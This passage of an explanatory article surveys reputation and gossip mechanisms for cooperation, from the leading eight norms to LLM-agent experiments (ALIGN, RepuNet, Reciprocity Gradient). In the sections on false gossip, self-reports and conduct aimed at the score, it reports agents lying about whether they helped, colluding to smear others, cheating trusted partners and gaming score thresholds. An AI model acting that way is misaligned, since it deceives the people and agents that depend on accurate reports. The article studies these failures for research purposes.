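| Donor's action | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
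|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Later theoretical work found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes make mistakes, as *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) recounts. Standing rules, however, need more information than image scoring does. To judge B's refusal, A has to know that B refused D and whether D was in bad standing at the time, so a count of B's refusals is not enough.

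Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in papers published in 2004 and 2006, examined all 4,096 combinations of 256 rules for judging donors and 16 rules for deciding when to help. The judging rules label a donor good or bad based on its action, its standing and the recipient's standing. Eight of these combinations, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation stable. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring. Under all eight, a donor that helps a good recipient becomes good whatever it did before, so an agent in bad standing can regain good standing. The eight differ in how they judge the treatment of bad recipients.

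### When agents disagree about each other

The leading eight were stable in a model where everyone agreed on each agent's standing. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as, in effect, having a central authority record every action and assign the labels. Agents that keep their own records can disagree about each other's standing.

Suppose agent A misreads contractor C's help as a refusal. When A later refuses C, it considers the refusal justified. Another client, R, still thinks C is good, so it judges the refusal unjustified and marks A as bad. If R then refuses A, agents that think well of A will mark R as bad. One wrong entry has led to others across the group, although every agent applied the same rule honestly.

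Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations of 50 players who tended to copy more successful ones. Players could adopt one of the "leading eight" reputation rules, always help or never help. They observed 90% of other players' interactions and misread 5% of those they saw. Simple standing, stern judging and two other rules each made up less than 1% of the strategies played. The most successful rule, consistent standing, made up 89%, but even with that rule the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Five of the eight rules sustained almost no cooperation. Players using stern judging ended up labelling others at random, and those using another rule came to consider everybody bad.

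Language-model agents that keep their own tables of reputations are in a similar position, and so are users of ERC-8004 who trust different raters.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) finds that cooperation can survive private and noisy information if players hold graded opinions of one another instead of judging each other simply good or bad. This is probably because one misread action then changes an opinion only slightly. Hilbe and colleagues suggest another remedy, that agents discuss what they have seen.

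### Last rounds and private records

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when self-interested agents have a reason to help. In its model, each agent alternates between donor and recipient and never meets the same partner twice. The discount factor, γ, is the value today of one unit of reward in the next round.

Suppose every action is public and a single refusal ends all help for good. An agent that keeps helping then receives

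−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − γ²)

while an agent that refuses receives nothing. Cooperation can therefore last if

γ ≥ *c*/*b*

With *b* at 5 and *c* at 1, γ must be at least 0.2. Helping is worth 1.5 when γ is 0.5, but −0.5 when γ is 0.1. The earlier limit on how much A can entrust to B uses the same kind of calculation.

This condition can be combined with Nowak and Sigmund's. If only an agent's last action counts and the next donor learns of it with probability *q*, helping is in the agent's interest when γ*q* is at least *c*/*b*. If γ is 0.5 and *c*/*b* is 0.2, the next donor would have to learn of the action at least 40% of the time.

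If agents know which round is last, they never cooperate. A donor in the last round refuses to help because no one can reward it afterwards. A donor in the round before also refuses, because it knows its conduct cannot change what happens in the last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Private records have the same effect. Only the recipient knows what the donor did, and the two will never meet again, so the donor's future does not depend on its choice.

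If recipients truthfully announce what donors did, this public gossip can replace public observation, and cooperation can last under the same condition on γ. But universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because no agent gains by being the only one to help. The theory therefore does not determine whether a group of language models will cooperate.

### ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models with ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip publicly. In the main experiment, nine agents running on the same model played the donation game for 36 rounds, with *c* at 1, *b* at 5 and γ at 0.99. Every pair met once, and each agent was the donor four times. After each round, the recipient published a short message in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. All agents could read every earlier message.

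The instructions described each agent as self-interested and told it to maximise its own discounted reward. They also stated either that the game would last exactly 36 rounds or that it would continue indefinitely, though every game stopped after 36. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. Unless the column heading indicates otherwise, the game had no stated end and γ was 0.99.

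| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 (reasoning) | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
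| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. The four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly followed the theory, helping when a good reputation would benefit them and almost never when the game had a known end. Some chat models helped even when it would not benefit them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had earlier also found cooperation in games with a known end, though Zhu and colleagues note that its results depended on favourable starting conditions.

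Zhu and colleagues regard such help as irrational, but it made the group better off. In the game with a known end, GPT-4o mini agents earned an average of 1.92 per round, while the reasoning models earned almost nothing.

The difference between chat and reasoning models is less clear than it looks from the averages. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the fairest comparison because it ran in both modes. In both, it never helped when there was no gossip or when the last round was known, and it nearly always helped when there was gossip and no stated end. The modes differed substantially only when γ was 0.1.

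The instructions in the main experiment also explained how to reason about equilibria. Without that explanation, the average across the eight models fell only slightly, from 86% to 83%. But Gemini rose from 60% to 91% and Llama fell from 94% to 58%, so the result for any one model may depend heavily on wording or chance.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying low quality, and buyers had to decide whether to pay more for a customised product. With public reviews, DeepSeek's reasoning mode supplied high quality 99% of the time, up from 11%, and its buyers chose customised products 95% of the time, up from 8%. GPT-4o mini, which had been very generous in the donation game, supplied high quality 13% of the time and sold no customised products.

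#### False and colluding gossip

Some of the gossip was false even though nobody had told the agents to lie. In one case, a Qwen3 agent received help, then told others that the donor had refused and advised them not to help that donor. Cooperation in the main experiment was often high despite such messages.

Letting donors report on themselves did much more damage, cutting average cooperation from 86% to 58%. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still always helped and always told the truth, but Llama's cooperation fell from 94% to 15%, and Qwen3 agents never helped and admitted it only 36% of the time. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that, with no track record yet to go on, later agents might not know whether to believe its claim or the recipient's. These results are a good reason not to let contractors write entries about their own work.

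In another test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues found that capable agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted false criticism. In such a small group, everyone can read the whole log and soon meets the colluders, so a market where one owner controls thousands of identities would be a much harder test.

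#### Words or numbers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the messages needed words by replacing each one with a 0 or a 1. When the agents weren't told what the digits meant, average cooperation fell to 43%, and o4-mini's fell from 98% to 20%. Average cooperation was 77% when all the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning.

Four of the eight models cooperated less when they used digits with explained meanings instead of open text, and the other four did as well or slightly better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such digits can't fully replace open text. However, each result comes from only five runs, and all four drops are small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents need to agree on what a rating means than that they need to write it in words.

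### RepuNet

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when agents in a multi-agent system (MAS) can also choose their partners. In the paper's system, RepuNet, the language model makes every update without a scoring formula.

After agent A deals with agent B, RepuNet prompts A's model to revise A's opinion of B, based on the previous opinion and the latest encounter. The new entry contains a sentence or two about B's conduct and a number from −1 to 1. The model also updates A's view of how others see it. It then answers yes or no to whether A should keep a link to B. Keeping the link makes B a likely future partner.

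If A is especially pleased or displeased, it can gossip about B to another agent, R. R then uses its model to revise its opinion of B and decide whether to keep any link with B. Gossip can break a link but cannot create one, because R must meet B before forming a new link.

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents in three scenarios, mainly with GPT-4o mini:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5.
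- In an energy-saving programme, agents decide whether to accept some inconvenience for the benefit of the group.
- In an investment game, an agent receives money that doubles in value, then either divides the proceeds as agreed or keeps more for itself.

The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
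|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations produced most of the improvement, and gossip added only 2 to 4 points when agents already had reputations. Gossip alone may have had a larger effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation was 46% with it and 9% without, but results with gossip alone varied widely.

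These rates combine two effects. Some agents may have behaved better to protect their reputations, while others may simply have lost their partners. Agents with high reputations did form dense clusters and cut off those with low ones. Some agents also started with instructions to value the group's welfare, so the experiment does not show that RepuNet would work among purely selfish agents.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, but about 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so even impartial gossip would have been mostly positive. This weakens Ren and colleagues' conclusion that language-model agents, unlike people, prefer to share praise. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, reasoning models usually criticised donors that refused to help, while chat models mostly commented neutrally. Neutral comments on bad conduct would make warnings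 rarer, much as inflated ratings do.

### Learning to manage a reputation

The agents in ALIGN and RepuNet respond to what they read, but their models do not change. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to decide how much to give others and how to rate them, with the agent's own reward as the only goal.

Such training is difficult because the reward for a good action arrives indirectly. Suppose each unit given lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. An agent that gives 0.1 more loses 0.1. If the recipient then rates the agent 0.08 higher, and a reputation is the average of four ratings, the agent's reputation rises by 0.02. If each later partner responds by giving 0.01 more, the agent gains 0.05 per partner and needs two such partners to make up the loss.

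An agent that learns only from its total reward can easily miss such a small and delayed effect. In the main test, agents trained with two standard methods ended up giving almost nothing. Lin and colleagues' agent instead uses what it observes to estimate how others act and rate, then calculates how changing its own behaviour would affect their ratings and, in turn, its future reward.

In one experiment, an agent was in a group with one member that never gave and one that gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were both high. The agent learned to vary both its gifts and its ratings, and earned 99% of a benchmark for full cooperation. When each pair met only once, this fell to 79% and the agent gave everybody the same rating. It still had a reason to protect its own reputation, but little reason to encourage partners it would not meet again.

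The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules. A population in which everyone learns at once could behave quite differently.

### Conduct aimed at the score

An agent that cares about its reputation may do only what improves its score. Nowak and Sigmund simulated players that helped only while their own score was below a limit. When everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while the player's own score was below 1, since a higher score would have brought no further benefit. Only 55% of interactions were cooperative.

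When each action had only a few observers, the most common limit rose to 4, because players needed to help more often to be sure that enough others had noticed.

Permission thresholds can have the same effect. If B needs a score of 0.80 to write to A's ledger, it has little reason to work harder once its score is safely above that. It could also protect its score by taking only easy jobs. A can reduce the problem by letting benefits rise gradually with the score and by recording which jobs B turns down.

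Training on reward can teach an agent to exploit its partners' good reputations as well as to earn its own. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lin and colleagues' agent learned to cheat partners in good standing because that gave the highest payoff. It did this against partners that used stern judging, a rule designed to punish such cheating.

### Exclusion after an error

In Zhu and colleagues' proofs, the threat of permanent exclusion deters cheating, but the proofs assume that every report is accurate. If 1% of reports falsely describe help as a refusal, an honest agent has a 63% chance of being falsely accused at least once in 100 jobs. Under a rule that never forgives, most honest agents would eventually lose their partners.

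The leading eight norms let an agent recover its reputation by helping someone in good standing. That works in the donation game because an agent with a bad reputation still gets turns as a donor, but in a market, a contractor that nobody hires has no chance to repair its record. RepuNet has the same problem when an agent loses all its links, and praise from a third party cannot restore them. The retests and platform-funded trial jobs described earlier would give such agents a chance to recover.

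### Loyalty to a harmful norm

Indirect reciprocity can enforce almost any rule. Suppose a group of contractors agrees to overcharge clients and gives a bad reputation to any member that tells a client. If the group uses stern judging, a member that keeps helping the informer also gets a bad reputation. Even a contractor that would prefer to charge honestly then has a reason to shun the informer.

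Every member could have an excellent reputation within the group because each reliably helps the others, but those ratings would not show how members treat clients. A should therefore give most weight to reports from the people and agents who bear the consequences of a contractor's work, and keep praise from other contractors separate.

Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems could exclude individuals unfairly or amplify biases. Their experiments and those in RepuNet reward conduct that benefits the whole group, so they don't measure how often language models would enforce a harmful norm.

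### From simulated groups to deployed agents

These experiments show what can happen, but they are poor guides to how much a record would improve behaviour in a real market. The agents in ALIGN know the exact costs and benefits, and are told in their instructions that a permanent message about them may affect how others treat them. A deployed contractor's model may never see its own record. In that case, the record can improve the contractor's conduct only if an operator reads it and changes the agent.

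The simulated agents also cannot return under a new name, and their actions cannot harm any client outside the group. Each ALIGN agent makes only four decisions as a donor in the main experiment, which leaves little time to build a reputation and then exploit it. Reading every earlier message would become impractical in a large market, so Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only those about the current partner, though whoever controls that search could then hide a warning.

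The models' training data probably included descriptions of games like these, and of gossip and punishment among people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may come from this training. The eight models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Cooperation rates vary between studies even without a reputation system. GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip in Zhu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 9% of the time without RepuNet in Ren and colleagues' version. The payoffs, instructions and choice of partners all differed, and any of these could have affected cooperation more than the reputation system did.
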